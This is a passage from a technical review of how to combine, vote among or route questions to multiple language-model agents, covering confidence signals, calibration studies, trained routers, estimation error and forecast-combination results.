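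When the oracle gain is small, a selector can easily do more harm than good. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) took five answers from one model to each GPQA-Diamond question, over three runs. Perfect selection would have replaced a wrong first answer with a right one in 18 of 594 cases, a gain of 3 percentage points. A language model that chose among the answers made 5 of these 18 corrections but also replaced 15 right first answers with wrong ones. Those 15 were only about 5% of the right first answers, but right first answers far outnumbered the wrong ones that selection could correct. A designer should subtract this harm from the gain before comparing the result with the cost.

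### Votes and models of matched quality

Voting doesn't require identifying the best agent for each question, but it has the same ceiling as routing. The June release also reported unweighted votes among all 455 sets of three models from a pool of 15. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate than the best of the three models on the harder questions, and 2 points less accurate on questions that most models could answer. Two weak models could outvote a strong one, so differences between the models' errors did not help much.

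A fairer test of diversity compares models of similar quality. Josef Chen ran one on MMLU-Pro with six models whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%, combining either three answers from different models or three from the best model alone (Self-MoA). Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the same model.

The different models were more accurate by an average of 2.7 points over 60 ways of dividing up the stored answers, with a range of 1 to 5 points. A lucky division is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the 60 comparisons reused the same answers, so they are not independent. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. All these results predate the audit, and those for MATH-500 relied on the grading that proved faulty.

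### Averaged beliefs can break the ceiling

The ceiling applies only to systems that return an answer some agent gave, and greedy decoding from averaged beliefs can return one that no agent ranked first. Suppose again that two agents prefer different wrong answers:

| | Right answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Agent 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
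| Average | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Product, rescaled | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both agents are wrong, so the question counts towards the co-failure rate and no router or vote could select the right answer. Averaging their beliefs gives the right answer, and multiplying them gives it with much more confidence. A system that writes a new answer from several drafts can also exceed the ceiling.

In a pool with a co-failure rate of 5%, selection can reach at most 95% accuracy. If averaging got a fifth of the co-failures right, its limit would be 96%. Its accuracy could be far lower, because averaging can also get questions wrong that the best agent gets right. The graded answers alone don't show how often either happens. To find out, a designer has to save the agents' probabilities during grading and then score the averages on the same questions.

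## Identify the best agent for each question and cost the mistakes

The oracle gain assumes a selector with access to which answers are right. A real router must estimate which agent is competent on questions like the one asked without that information, and every mistake adds to its routing regret.

Sometimes no router can identify the best agent for each question. Suppose two agents are each right on half of all questions, and never on the same ones. Choosing the best agent every time would get every question right, so the oracle gain is 50 percentage points. But if the questions that suit agent 1 look just like those that suit agent 2, any router that sees only the question will be right half the time.

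For this reason Shihab and colleagues define the most that any router could gain from a given signal, such as the subject of the question. This quantity lies between the oracle gain and the gain of a trained router. For a signal with a few possible values, it is the average accuracy of the best agent for each value, weighted by how common each value is, minus the accuracy of the best single agent. If the result is close to zero, more training won't help, and the designer needs a different signal. If it is large, a trained router may still fail to achieve that gain, and may even do worse than the best single agent.

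### Signals of local competence

The available signals are the question's features, such as its subject, length and resemblance to earlier questions. Once the agents have answered, their confidence and their agreement with each other are also available.

A system can ask an agent how confident it is, or calculate confidence from the agent's belief. Bause and colleagues use entropy, which measures how spread out the belief is. With d options, and with s for the probability that agent j gives each option, agent j's confidence is

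Cⱼ = 1 + (Σ s log s) / log d,

where the sum runs over the options. Confidence is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when every option gets the same probability. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the top option's lead over the runner-up.

An agent's confidence may mean more in comparison with the rest of the group. Bause and colleagues define relative confidence as an agent's confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent. They also count how many other agents favour the same answer. For the planet question, the signals are:

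| | Favourite | Confidence | Relative confidence | Lead of top option | Others that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Jupiter | 0.42 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | Saturn | 0.14 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | Saturn | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 |

Choosing by confidence selects agent 1, which is right, while choosing by agreement selects Saturn, which is wrong. On another question, the reverse could easily happen. Agent 1 would have been just as confident if it had put its 0.8 on Saturn.

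A router can turn each agent's confidence Cⱼ into a weight proportional to exp(βCⱼ). At β = 0 the weights are equal, and at β = 10 the three agents get 86%, 5% and 8%. As β grows, the router approaches hard routing to the most confident agent.

### When following the most confident agent pays

Suppose a router gives all the weight to the most confident agent. According to Bause and colleagues, it beats a fixed ensemble with weights fⱼ when

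average of (Σ fⱼrⱼ − lowest rⱼ) > average regret + average of D_f.

The left side is the ensemble's loss from giving weight to agents other than the best one for the question. The formula is the earlier break-even condition for hard routing, with the loss from choosing the wrong agent written as a separate term.

In the astronomy and law example, the left side is 0.56 − 0.41 = 0.15 and the equal mixture's diversity is 0.12, so routing beats the equal mixture only if the average regret is below 0.03. Agent 1 is the most confident in both subjects, so a confidence router sends it every question, and the average regret is 0.09, as calculated earlier. The router therefore has a risk of 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the equal mixture.

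A router can use confidence to choose an agent if risk falls as confidence rises and the relationship is roughly the same for every agent. An agent's confidence may be a good guide to which of its own answers are right but still be too high compared with other agents' confidence. A router that compares raw confidence would then choose that agent too often.

### How many routing errors a system can afford

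Bause and colleagues work out how reliable a router has to be in their idealized case, where the agents' areas of expertise are equally large and don't overlap. Suppose, for example, that there are five agents and ten options. The expert puts 0.9 on the right answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The other four agents have no information about the question and put 0.1 on every option.

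The expert's Brier loss is 0.011 and a non-expert's is 0.900. The equal-weight ensemble puts 0.26 on the right answer and has a loss of 0.608. A router that picks a non-expert on a share δ of questions has a risk of

(1 − δ) × 0.011 + δ × 0.900,

which is below 0.608 as long as δ is less than about 67%. In general, if the expert puts p on the right answer, the non-experts put u on it and the ensemble puts q on it, hard routing wins when

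δ < [(1 − q)² − (1 − p)²] / [(1 − u)² − (1 − p)²].

To stay within the 67% limit, a router has to beat chance by a fair margin, since picking one of five agents at random would be wrong 80% of the time. With two agents, the ensemble puts 0.5 on the right answer and the limit is 30%, compared with 50% for random picking. The limit rises with the number of agents because a larger ensemble gives the expert's belief less weight.

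The conclusion is different if users see only an answer. As in the earlier three-agent version, the ensemble's top answer is always right, and hard routing matches that only if the router never makes a mistake. When the router picks a non-expert, the answer is a guess among ten options, wrong 90% of the time. A router that errs on half the questions has a Brier loss of 0.46, lower than the ensemble's, but is only 55% accurate.

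Even the advantage in Brier loss depends on the ensemble being a plain average. An agent that gives every option the same probability has no effect on a product of beliefs, so log-linear pooling would return the expert's belief exactly, without a router.

### When the non-experts share a wrong answer

In the second case that Bause and colleagues analyse, the non-experts favour the same wrong answer. If there are still five agents and ten options, and each non-expert puts 0.55 on that answer and 0.05 on each of the other nine, including the right one, the ensemble puts 0.44 on the wrong answer and 0.22 on the right one. The non-experts then outvote the expert every time.

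| | Non-experts know nothing | Non-experts share a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brier loss of the expert | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Brier loss of a non-expert | 0.900 | 1.225 |
| Brier loss of the ensemble | 0.608 | 0.818 |
| Routing errors allowed under Brier loss | 67% | 66% |
| Accuracy of the ensemble | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a router that errs half the time | 55% | 50% |

The limit under Brier loss barely changes, because the shared error raises both the ensemble's loss and the non-experts' losses. But the result reverses for accuracy, because even a router that picked agents at random would be right 20% of the time, while the ensemble would never be right. Log-linear pooling is worse than averaging here, since multiplying the four non-experts' beliefs puts more than 99% of the probability on the wrong answer.

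A designer therefore needs to know whether the weaker agents tend to make the same error on questions that are too hard for them. If they do, a router can still be much more accurate than an ensemble even when it often fails to choose the expert. The ensemble's top answer is hard to beat if the weaker agents make different errors.

### Confidently wrong agents

In both cases the expert is the most confident agent, so a router that picks agents by confidence never makes a mistake. It would make one if a wrong agent were more confident than the expert.

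In the earlier example, the non-experts know nothing. If one of them instead puts 0.95 on a wrong option on some questions, the router follows it and has a loss of 1.89 on those questions, about twice its loss from following an agent that knows nothing. The ensemble gives the same agent only a fifth of the weight, and the ensemble's loss rises only from 0.61 to 0.67. The ensemble has the lower average risk if more than about 33% of questions have such an agent, compared with a limit of 67% when errors were harmless.

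A router's regret is its error rate multiplied by the average extra risk per error, so the error rate alone is a poor measure of regret. Regret is close to zero when a router often picks the worse of two nearly equal agents. But it can be large even when a router errs on only a tenth of questions, if those errors come from choosing an overconfident agent. Confidence routing is prone to such errors because it selects for confidence.

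### How well models' confidence tracks correctness

Recent models can partly predict which problems they can solve, but the probabilities they state can be far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state a probability for each. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%).

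The model ranked the problems much better than it estimated its chances of solving them. A randomly chosen success had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, and some of the problems had similar solutions. The model had also chosen the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the study can't show how it would rate problems it expected to fail on.

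A router can decide which problems one model should attempt if the model's confidence scores rank the problems well. To choose between models, it also needs scores that are comparable across models. Otherwise, it would always choose a model with 62% confidence and a 10% success rate over one with 40% confidence and a 40% success rate. A designer can correct for this by replacing each model's confidence score with its past success rate at that score, which requires labeled questions for every model.

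ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences between models. They asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options and had each model state the probability that its answer was right. The questions tested spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the recall of specific words from well-known books, and some had answers that a model could not be expected to know. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (one for right, zero for wrong). A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

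Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. In a pool containing both, a router that compared stated confidence would probably choose Flash-Lite too often and Opus too rarely. These scores also reflect accuracy, so they don't isolate calibration. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested.

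Small models' stated confidence can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Entropy calculated from the models' raw scores separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cites a benchmark of eight uncertainty measures for routing with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity and perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, both did better than stated confidence.

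Agreement among repeated answers can also help predict whether an answer is right. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) took majority votes over four answers to each of 100 questions, and 62 of the votes were right. It then predicted which votes were right from seven signals, most of which measured how much the answers agreed. Of the 50 votes with the highest predicted chance of being right, 47 were right. It fitted and tested the prediction on the same 100 questions, but never tested it on a question used to fit it.

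A system can use a model's confidence to decide when to pass a question to another model. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), sending the questions the model answered least confidently to a GPT model raised the score on a multilingual knowledge test from 89.57% to 92.73%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen questions raised it only to 90.22%, so most of the gain came from choosing which questions to send. On two other tasks, the best choice of second model added only 0.40 and 0.68 points.

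All these results concern one model's confidence across many questions. Routing to the most confident agent means comparing several models' confidence on the same question, which is a harder test. On the disputed questions in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the most confident model was right slightly less often than a majority vote.

### Which agents get the weight in a discussion

When agents discuss a question, no designer sets the weights, but researchers can infer them afterwards. Bause and colleagues did this for their five-agent, five-round discussions, in which every agent saw the others' contributions. They used GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (300 questions across many subjects), BBQ (300 questions designed to reveal social bias) and CommonsenseQA (100 questions). Some groups had no special instructions.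 In others, the agents had different areas of expertise, communication styles or roles, including a doctor and a careless student.

They inferred the weights with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people's opinions change. In each round, agent i's new belief is

γᵢ × initial belief + (1 − γᵢ) × [αᵢ × current belief + (1 − αᵢ) × weighted average of the others' current beliefs].

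Here γᵢ is the agent's stubbornness, or how strongly its initial belief pulls on it, and αᵢ is its tendency to keep its current belief. If the process runs until beliefs stop changing, each agent's final belief is a weighted average of everyone's initial beliefs. Averaging the final beliefs gives the group one set of weights on those initial beliefs.

For example, suppose two agents have stubbornness of 0.5 and 0.1, and αᵢ is zero for both. The final beliefs satisfy

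b₁ = 0.5s₁ + 0.5b₂ and b₂ = 0.1s₂ + 0.9b₁.

Solving for b₁ and b₂ and averaging them gives a weight of 86% on the first agent's initial belief and 14% on the second's. The more stubborn agent therefore has more influence, whether or not it is right.

The model fitted the discussions closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.002 in the predicted probabilities. The groups usually reached consensus. Confidence, particularly relative to the rest of the group, was the main predictor of which few agents had most of the influence. A classifier using confidence and other variables, such as agreement, role and competence, identified the most influential agent 90% of the time. More competent agents also tended to have more influence, but that relationship was weaker. The discussions therefore behaved much like a router that follows confidence, and had the same weakness.

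Bause and colleagues compared the accuracy of these discussions with two alternatives that use only the initial beliefs. One is a plain average, and the other is an ensemble whose constant weights they fitted over all the questions. For groups with no special instructions, the accuracies in per cent were:

| | Plain average | Fitted ensemble | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | 80.4 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
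| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 14B | 56.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 72B | 69.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| BBQ, GPT-5.4 Mini | 91.6 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| BBQ, Qwen 14B | 86.6 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| BBQ, Qwen 72B | 88.2 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-5.4 Mini | 72.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen 14B | 77.5 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen 72B | 80.3 | 79.9 | 79.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, discussion came first with all three models, but the intervals overlap. With GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, discussion scored 82.6 ± 2.7, and the alternatives scored 80.4 ± 1.3 and 82.0 ± 1.3. Across all four kinds of instructions, discussion was strictly the most accurate in 11 of 12 set-ups on MMLU-Pro, 5 of 12 on BBQ and 1 of 12 on CommonsenseQA. This consistency on MMLU-Pro suggests that discussion has a small but real advantage on that dataset, but there is no sign of a general advantage on the other two.

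The condition for hard routing concerns Brier loss, so these accuracies don't test it. As the idealized case shows, a system can do better on one measure and worse on the other. The agents also exchanged reasoning, so some of the gain on MMLU-Pro may have come from agents noticing their mistakes rather than from a better choice of whom to follow. A more direct test would take the agents' initial beliefs, give all the weight to the most confident agent, and compare the resulting Brier loss with that of the average.

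### Trained routers against the best single model

A trained router can learn from past results which model suits which question, without relying on the models' own confidence. *LLMRouterBench* compared several such routers with GPT-5, the best single model in a pool of 13 leading models. The best router's average accuracy was 4% higher than GPT-5's in relative terms, and a router could match GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others failed to beat GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, though this may be partly because it chose from its own pool of models.

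Barrak, Fourati and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *CARGO*. Their system picked the top-ranked of four models for 76.4% of prompts, while always choosing the model that most often ranked first would have been right for roughly 40%. The router predicts a score for each model from the text of the prompt, and if the top two scores are close, a second classifier chooses between those two. The same four models did the ranking by comparing pairs of responses, including their own, without being told which model had written them. An error rate of 24% looks low compared with the limits in the idealized case, but the regret depends on how much worse the chosen response was. The models are also now old.

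In *The Routing Plateau*, very different routers reached almost the same accuracy. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of the leaders simply looks up the most similar earlier questions and picks the model that did best on them. Leading routers disagreed about which model to use on up to 70% of questions, but each gained about as many right answers as it lost by choosing differently.

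The same study measured how often a router ranks a model that answers correctly above one that doesn't. The method that looks up similar questions did this 67% to 89% of the time across the five benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this comes from knowing which models are strong in general. On questions that only a small part of the pool could answer, the routers still chose the generally strongest models about as often as usual, even though the right answers came from a much wider range of models. Such questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and perfect selection. *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) describes an extreme form of this, in which trained routers settle on a small set of preferred models.

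Routers do distinguish broad categories of question, but they may choose the wrong model for a category. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2026) found that one router sent every coding and mathematics question to the most powerful model, even when a simpler one could have answered it. The router also gave weaker models the attempts to get around safety rules, which raised the risk of a harmful answer. Even so, choosing one model per type of task would have recovered most of the improvable questions in Lee's tests. The rest would require a router that can tell apart questions of the same type.

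Large differences between agents don't guarantee a large gain either. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of running an agent on business tasks, and the best one varied with the task and the underlying model. Choosing a method separately for each question raised the overall score on the question-answering tasks from 0.725, for the best fixed method, to 0.729. A gain that small would disappear if the selector cost much to run or did slightly worse on new tasks.

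Giving a router better information may help more than training it better. *Lookahead Routing for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a router did much better when it was given the models' responses as well as the question. Getting those responses means running every model, so the researchers trained a small model to predict an internal representation of what each candidate would write, without generating the text. Across seven benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics and coding, their router scored 7.7% higher on average than the best earlier one.

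## Decide when competence is estimated from little data

The tests so far use each agent's true risk, but a designer has only an estimate based on graded questions. With few graded questions, the agent that looks best may have been lucky.

Suppose ten agents are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and a designer grades them all on the same 50 questions. On average, the top score will be about 80%, but a router that gives the top scorer all the weight will be right on only 70% of new questions. If one of the ten were instead right 75% of the time, it would get the top score only about a quarter of the time.

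The same problem affects the Brier test, which gives agent k all the weight only if its lead over every other agent is at least the squared distance between their beliefs. That lead has to be estimated from labeled questions. In the astronomy example, A is right 80% of the time, and agent 1 should get all the weight only if A is right at least 90% of the time. With a sample of ten questions, there is a 38% chance that A is right for at least nine of them, so agent 1 often passes a test it should fail. The chance of wrongly passing falls to 21% with 20 questions, 5% with 50 and 0.6% with 100.

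A router needs these estimates for each kind of question. If 400 graded questions cover 20 kinds, there are only 20 for each.

### Why selection needs more data than mixing

Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, compare rules that must select one of M candidates with rules that can mix them. Both kinds of rule learn from n observations and try to do as well as the best candidate. The excess risk is how far they fall short of it on average. Under squared loss, every selection rule has a worst-case excess risk of at least order

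√(log M / n),

while a suitable mixture has an excess risk of at most order

log M / n.

Quadrupling the number of observations halves the first quantity and quarters the second. For ten candidates and 100 observations, they are 0.15 and 0.023, before each is multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem.

The square root comes from near ties. Suppose that the difference between two agents' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 from one question to the next. Over 100 labeled questions, the average difference then has a standard deviation of 0.05. If a designer picks whichever agent did better on those questions, the results are approximately:

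| True lead of the better agent | Chance of picking the worse agent | Expected extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46% | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 34% | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.008 |
| 0.10 | 2% | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | under 0.01% | almost 0 |

Choosing the wrong agent is common when the best agent's lead is tiny, but little is lost. A larger lead makes mistakes more harmful but rarer, so the expected loss is highest when the lead is slightly smaller than the noise. This maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, as the noise does. For any fixed lead, the chance of a wrong pick falls much faster as data accumulate, so selecting one agent loses almost nothing when there is a clear winner.

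Juditsky and colleagues prove their lower bound with a near tie of this kind. One candidate leads all the others by (σ/2)√(log M/n), where σ is the noise in a single observation. In a large pool, chance improves the estimated performance of the luckiest other candidate by nearly three times that much, so no selection rule can reliably find the leader. The candidates also make such different predictions that their mixture would beat the leader even if the designer knew every risk exactly.

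Mixing works well when two agents have similar risks. If their beliefs differ, averaging them gains diversity, and if their beliefs are nearly the same, how the weight is divided hardly matters.

The mixing rule that Juditsky and colleagues analyze, mirror averaging, has three steps:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. After each graded question, add each agent's loss to its running total, and make each weight proportional to exp(−total/β).
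3. Average the weights over all the rounds, beginning with the equal weights, and use the result.

A larger β makes the weights change more slowly. Suppose β = 4 and three agents keep incurring the losses they had on the planet question (0.06, 0.62 and 0.86). Step 2 gives them weights of 37%, 32% and 31% after one question, and 72%, 18% and 10% after ten.

Brier loss meets the conditions of their theorem at β = 4, so the average risk is guaranteed to be at most 4 log M / n above the best agent's. For ten agents, that is 0.092 with 100 questions and 0.009 with 1,000. A bound of 0.092 is too large to be a useful guarantee, though the actual excess may be far smaller. Under log loss, β = 1 is enough, and the bound is log M / n. Each agent's weight in step 2 is then proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, as in Bayes' rule with equal starting odds.

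These guarantees compare the mixture with the best single agent, not with the best mixture. If agents 1 and 2 answered enough astronomy questions, mirror averaging would give agent 1 almost all the weight. The risk would then be about 0.34, although the best mixture of the two has a risk of 0.32.

Matching the best mixture takes more data than matching the best single agent. *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2006) gives the best achievable excess risk relative to the best mixture as order M/n, for M candidates and n observations, when M is at most √n. For ten agents and 400 questions, M/n is 0.025, compared with 0.006 for log M / n, the corresponding rate for the best single agent.

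The fast rate also depends on averaging the beliefs. A system that uses the weights to pick one agent at random loses the advantage over selection.

### Estimated weights often lose to equal weights

Forecasters have long known that the best mixture is hard to find. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reports that when Stock and Watson compared many weighting schemes in 2004, the best ones often adapted little or not at all to the data. They named this the forecast combination puzzle, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). It is a puzzle because the optimal weights cannot do worse than equal weights, but estimated weights often do.

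The main explanation is estimation error, and for two agents the arithmetic is short. Let w be the weight on agent 1, w* its best value, and d the expected squared distance between the two beliefs. The risk is then

lowest possible risk + d(w − w*)².

Equal weights increase the loss by d(½ − w*)² over the best weights. An unbiased estimate of w* increases it by d times the variance of the estimate, on average. Estimating the weight is therefore better than using equal weights only when the standard error of the estimate is smaller than the distance between w* and ½.

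For agents 1 and 2 in the astronomy example, w* is two thirds, so the standard error has to be below one sixth. That takes about 60 labeled questions. The expected risks with different amounts of data are:

| Labeled questions | Pick the apparent better agent | Estimate the best weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.341 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.325 |
| 200 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.325 |

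With ten questions, equal weights do best and selection does worst. Estimated weights overtake equal weights before 200 questions, but even then they gain only 0.003. Selection never catches up in this example, because its risk can't fall below agent 1's 0.34.

Smith and Wallis showed in 2009 that, because of estimation error, a simple average can beat estimated weights when the optimal weights are close to equal. The review *Forecast combinations* describes two later additions. Elliott worked out how large the gain from optimal weights can be, and found that it is often too small to make up for estimation error. Claeskens and colleagues took the estimation of the weights into account when deriving the optimal ones. Estimated weights are random, but the usual formulas, including Bates and Granger's, treat them as fixed and so overstate how well the combination performs.

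Estimation error is one of several proposed causes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* also cites Hendry and Clements, who showed that estimated weights can do worse than a simple average when all the models are wrong and the process being forecast changes abruptly. A router faces a similar problem when a provider updates a model, because the old grades were for a model no longer in use. Huang and Lee suggest that forecasts are often so weak that the optimal weights are nearly equal anyway.

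*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the standard tests of forecast accuracy generally can't distinguish between combinations of the same models with different weights, because the variability of the models themselves can hide even large differences due to the weights. A designer who finds no significant difference between estimated and equal weights has therefore learned little about which is better, and might as well use equal weights, which are simpler.

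When there is little evidence about forecasters, Krüger considers it a plausible default to assume that they perform equally well. But this is a poor assumption for agents known to differ greatly, such as the nine small models that Rozza and colleagues combined. Equal weights are a good default for several strong general-purpose models, but make much less sense when one agent specializes in the subject and the others are weak in it.

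### Choosing between two advisers

People face a similar decision when they have made an estimate and then hear someone else's. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) found that people mostly either choose one of the two estimates or average them. Its PAR model compares these strategies using the probability of spotting the more accurate estimate, the difference in accuracy, and redundancy, meaning how much the estimates share the same information and errors.

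For squared error, the three combine into one condition. Let r₁ be the better adviser's risk, r₂ the worse adviser's, d the expected squared distance between their estimates, and P the chance of spotting the better adviser. Choosing has an expected risk of Pr₁ + (1 − P)r₂, and averaging has a risk of (r₁ + r₂)/2 − d/4. Choosing therefore wins when

(P − ½)(r₂ − r₁) > d/4.

At P = 1, this is the earlier condition for hard routing between two equally weighted agents. The table shows how many times larger the worse adviser's mean squared error has to be before choosing wins:

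| Chance of spotting the better adviser | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 11 | 2.7 |
| 75% | averaging always wins | 4.0 |
| 60% | averaging always wins | averaging always wins |

If two advisers' errors are independent, someone who spots the better adviser three times out of four should average their answers rather than choose one, no matter how bad the worse adviser is. Shared errors make choosing more attractive because averaging can't cancel them.

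*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the threshold of three for independent errors. It also reports that in four experiments by Soll and Larrick, people chose one estimate in close to 50% of cases, averaged in about 20%, and used unequal weights in most of the rest. According to the PAR model, averaging is better in most situations, so many people chose one estimate when they should have averaged.

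People don't always do this. In the experiment in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, people judging proportions of color received recommendations from a machine and used averaging extensively. The paper suggests that the difference may arise because the judgments were all of the same kind and because Soll and Larrick had not told their participants how accurate each answer was.

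Unequal weights are a third option, but they also depend on judging relative accuracy. If two estimates are independent and unbiased, the best weights are inversely proportional to their error variances. Bednarik and Schultze ask what happens when a person gets the ratio of the variances wrong. Suppose someone overestimates their own accuracy relative to the adviser's by a factor of three. Their formulas give the following error variances for the final estimate, where the person's initial estimate has a variance of 1:

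| Adviser's true error variance | Choose | Weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1/9 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When the adviser's variance is half the person's, a person who has to choose between their own judgment and the adviser's wrongly ignores the adviser. Weighting the two limits the damage because the adviser still gets 40% of the weight. When the adviser is far better, even a badly biased person notices, and choosing becomes slightly better than weighting. A router that compares models' stated confidence can also wrongly ignore the better model.

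### Select only when the lead is clear

The PAR model needs the chance of spotting the better adviser, which a designer may not know. A statistical test gives a more direct way to decide whether the evidence is good enough for selection. Kuncheva (2002), in *Switching between selection and fusion in combining classifiers*, uses one to decide separately for each region of the input space:

1. Divide the inputs into regions by clustering.
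2. In each region, nominate the classifier that did best on labeled examples.
3. Test whether its lead over the others is statistically significant.
4. If it is, use that classifier alone in the region.
5. Otherwise, combine all the classifiers there.

Kuncheva uses decision templates to combine them. The template for a class is the typical pattern of all the classifiers' outputs on examples of that class, and the system picks the class whose template best matches the outputs for the new input. Kuncheva compared the switching scheme with each of its two parts alone, and with majority voting, simple averages, products and several other methods. The tests used five data sets, with teams of similar neural networks and teams of different kinds of classifier. Kuncheva uses the results to discuss when to combine classifiers and how the differences between them can mislead a selection method.

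The significance test prevents a designer from acting on a lead that could easily be luck. Suppose the nominated agent and its closest rival answer 40 questions. The nominated agent is right on nine that the rival misses, and the reverse happens on three. That is a lead of 15 percentage points, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Kuncheva's rule would therefore combine the agents. If the split were twelve to two, the chance would be only about 1%, and the rule would select the nominated agent. The test has to be stricter when there are many agents, for the same reason as the earlier limit on the best agent's accuracy.

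But an agent with a statistically significant lead should not necessarily work alone. After 1,000 astronomy questions, agent 1's lead of 0.06 over agent 2 would typically be about four standard errors, yet an equal mixture of the two would still have lower risk than agent 1 alone. Under Brier loss, a designer should test whether the lead exceeds the squared distance between the agents' beliefs, which is 0.18 here, rather than whether it exceeds zero. More data makes the two tests more likely to disagree, with the test against zero selecting agent 1 alone and the test against 0.18 rejecting that choice.

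Either way, the rule falls back on the combination when the evidence is unclear, so the combination has to be reasonable. On the astronomy questions, the equal mixture of all three agents has a risk of 0.40, which is worse than agent 1's, so falling back on it would do more harm than selecting agent 1 too early.

### Sharp and gradual allocation among seven experts

*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi, 2026) tested hard and soft allocation both during and after expert training. The seven experts were LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompts came from seven safety benchmarks on topics such as privacy and jailbreaks. Each expert had a position in a space of prompt traits, and a mathematical game assigned it a share of each prompt based on how well its position matched the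 prompt. The shares determined how much each expert learned from a prompt and later served as the routing weights.

They first compared five ways of using the shares in training. The table gives each method's reduction in log loss compared with a single generalist trained on all the data. The loss is the average a system would have if it picked one expert at random for each prompt, with the shares as probabilities.

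| Experts that learn from each prompt | Improvement over the generalist |
|---|---|
| All seven, in proportion to their shares | 0.069 |
| The three with the largest shares, in proportion to their shares | 0.042 |
| The three with the largest shares, equally | 0.032 |
| Three drawn at random according to the shares | 0.028 |
| One drawn at random according to the shares | −0.016 |

Hard top-1, the last method, gave the largest share to the expert with the lowest loss on 70.6% of prompts, and the first method did so on 70.5%. Yet hard top-1 had the worst log loss and the first method had the best. Lovett and colleagues point out that agreement between the largest share and the lowest loss shows only which expert wins, not how good that expert is or how much worse the others are when the shares favor the wrong one.

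The methods produced different experts, so this doesn't show that mixing finished agents beats selecting one. Hard top-1 trained each expert on a random subset of roughly a seventh of the prompts, while the first method trained each expert on every prompt, weighting some more than others. The hard-trained experts did worse even with perfect selection for each prompt. All five results also come from using one expert at a time, so diversity did not contribute to them.

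A second comparison kept the same seven experts and changed only how the system used them:

| Use of the finished experts | Improvement over the generalist |
|---|---|
| Mix all seven according to the shares | 0.109 |
| Mix the three with the largest shares | 0.109 |
| Use only the one with the largest share | 0.085 |
| Mix all seven equally | 0.066 |
| Pick one at random with equal chances | −0.414 |

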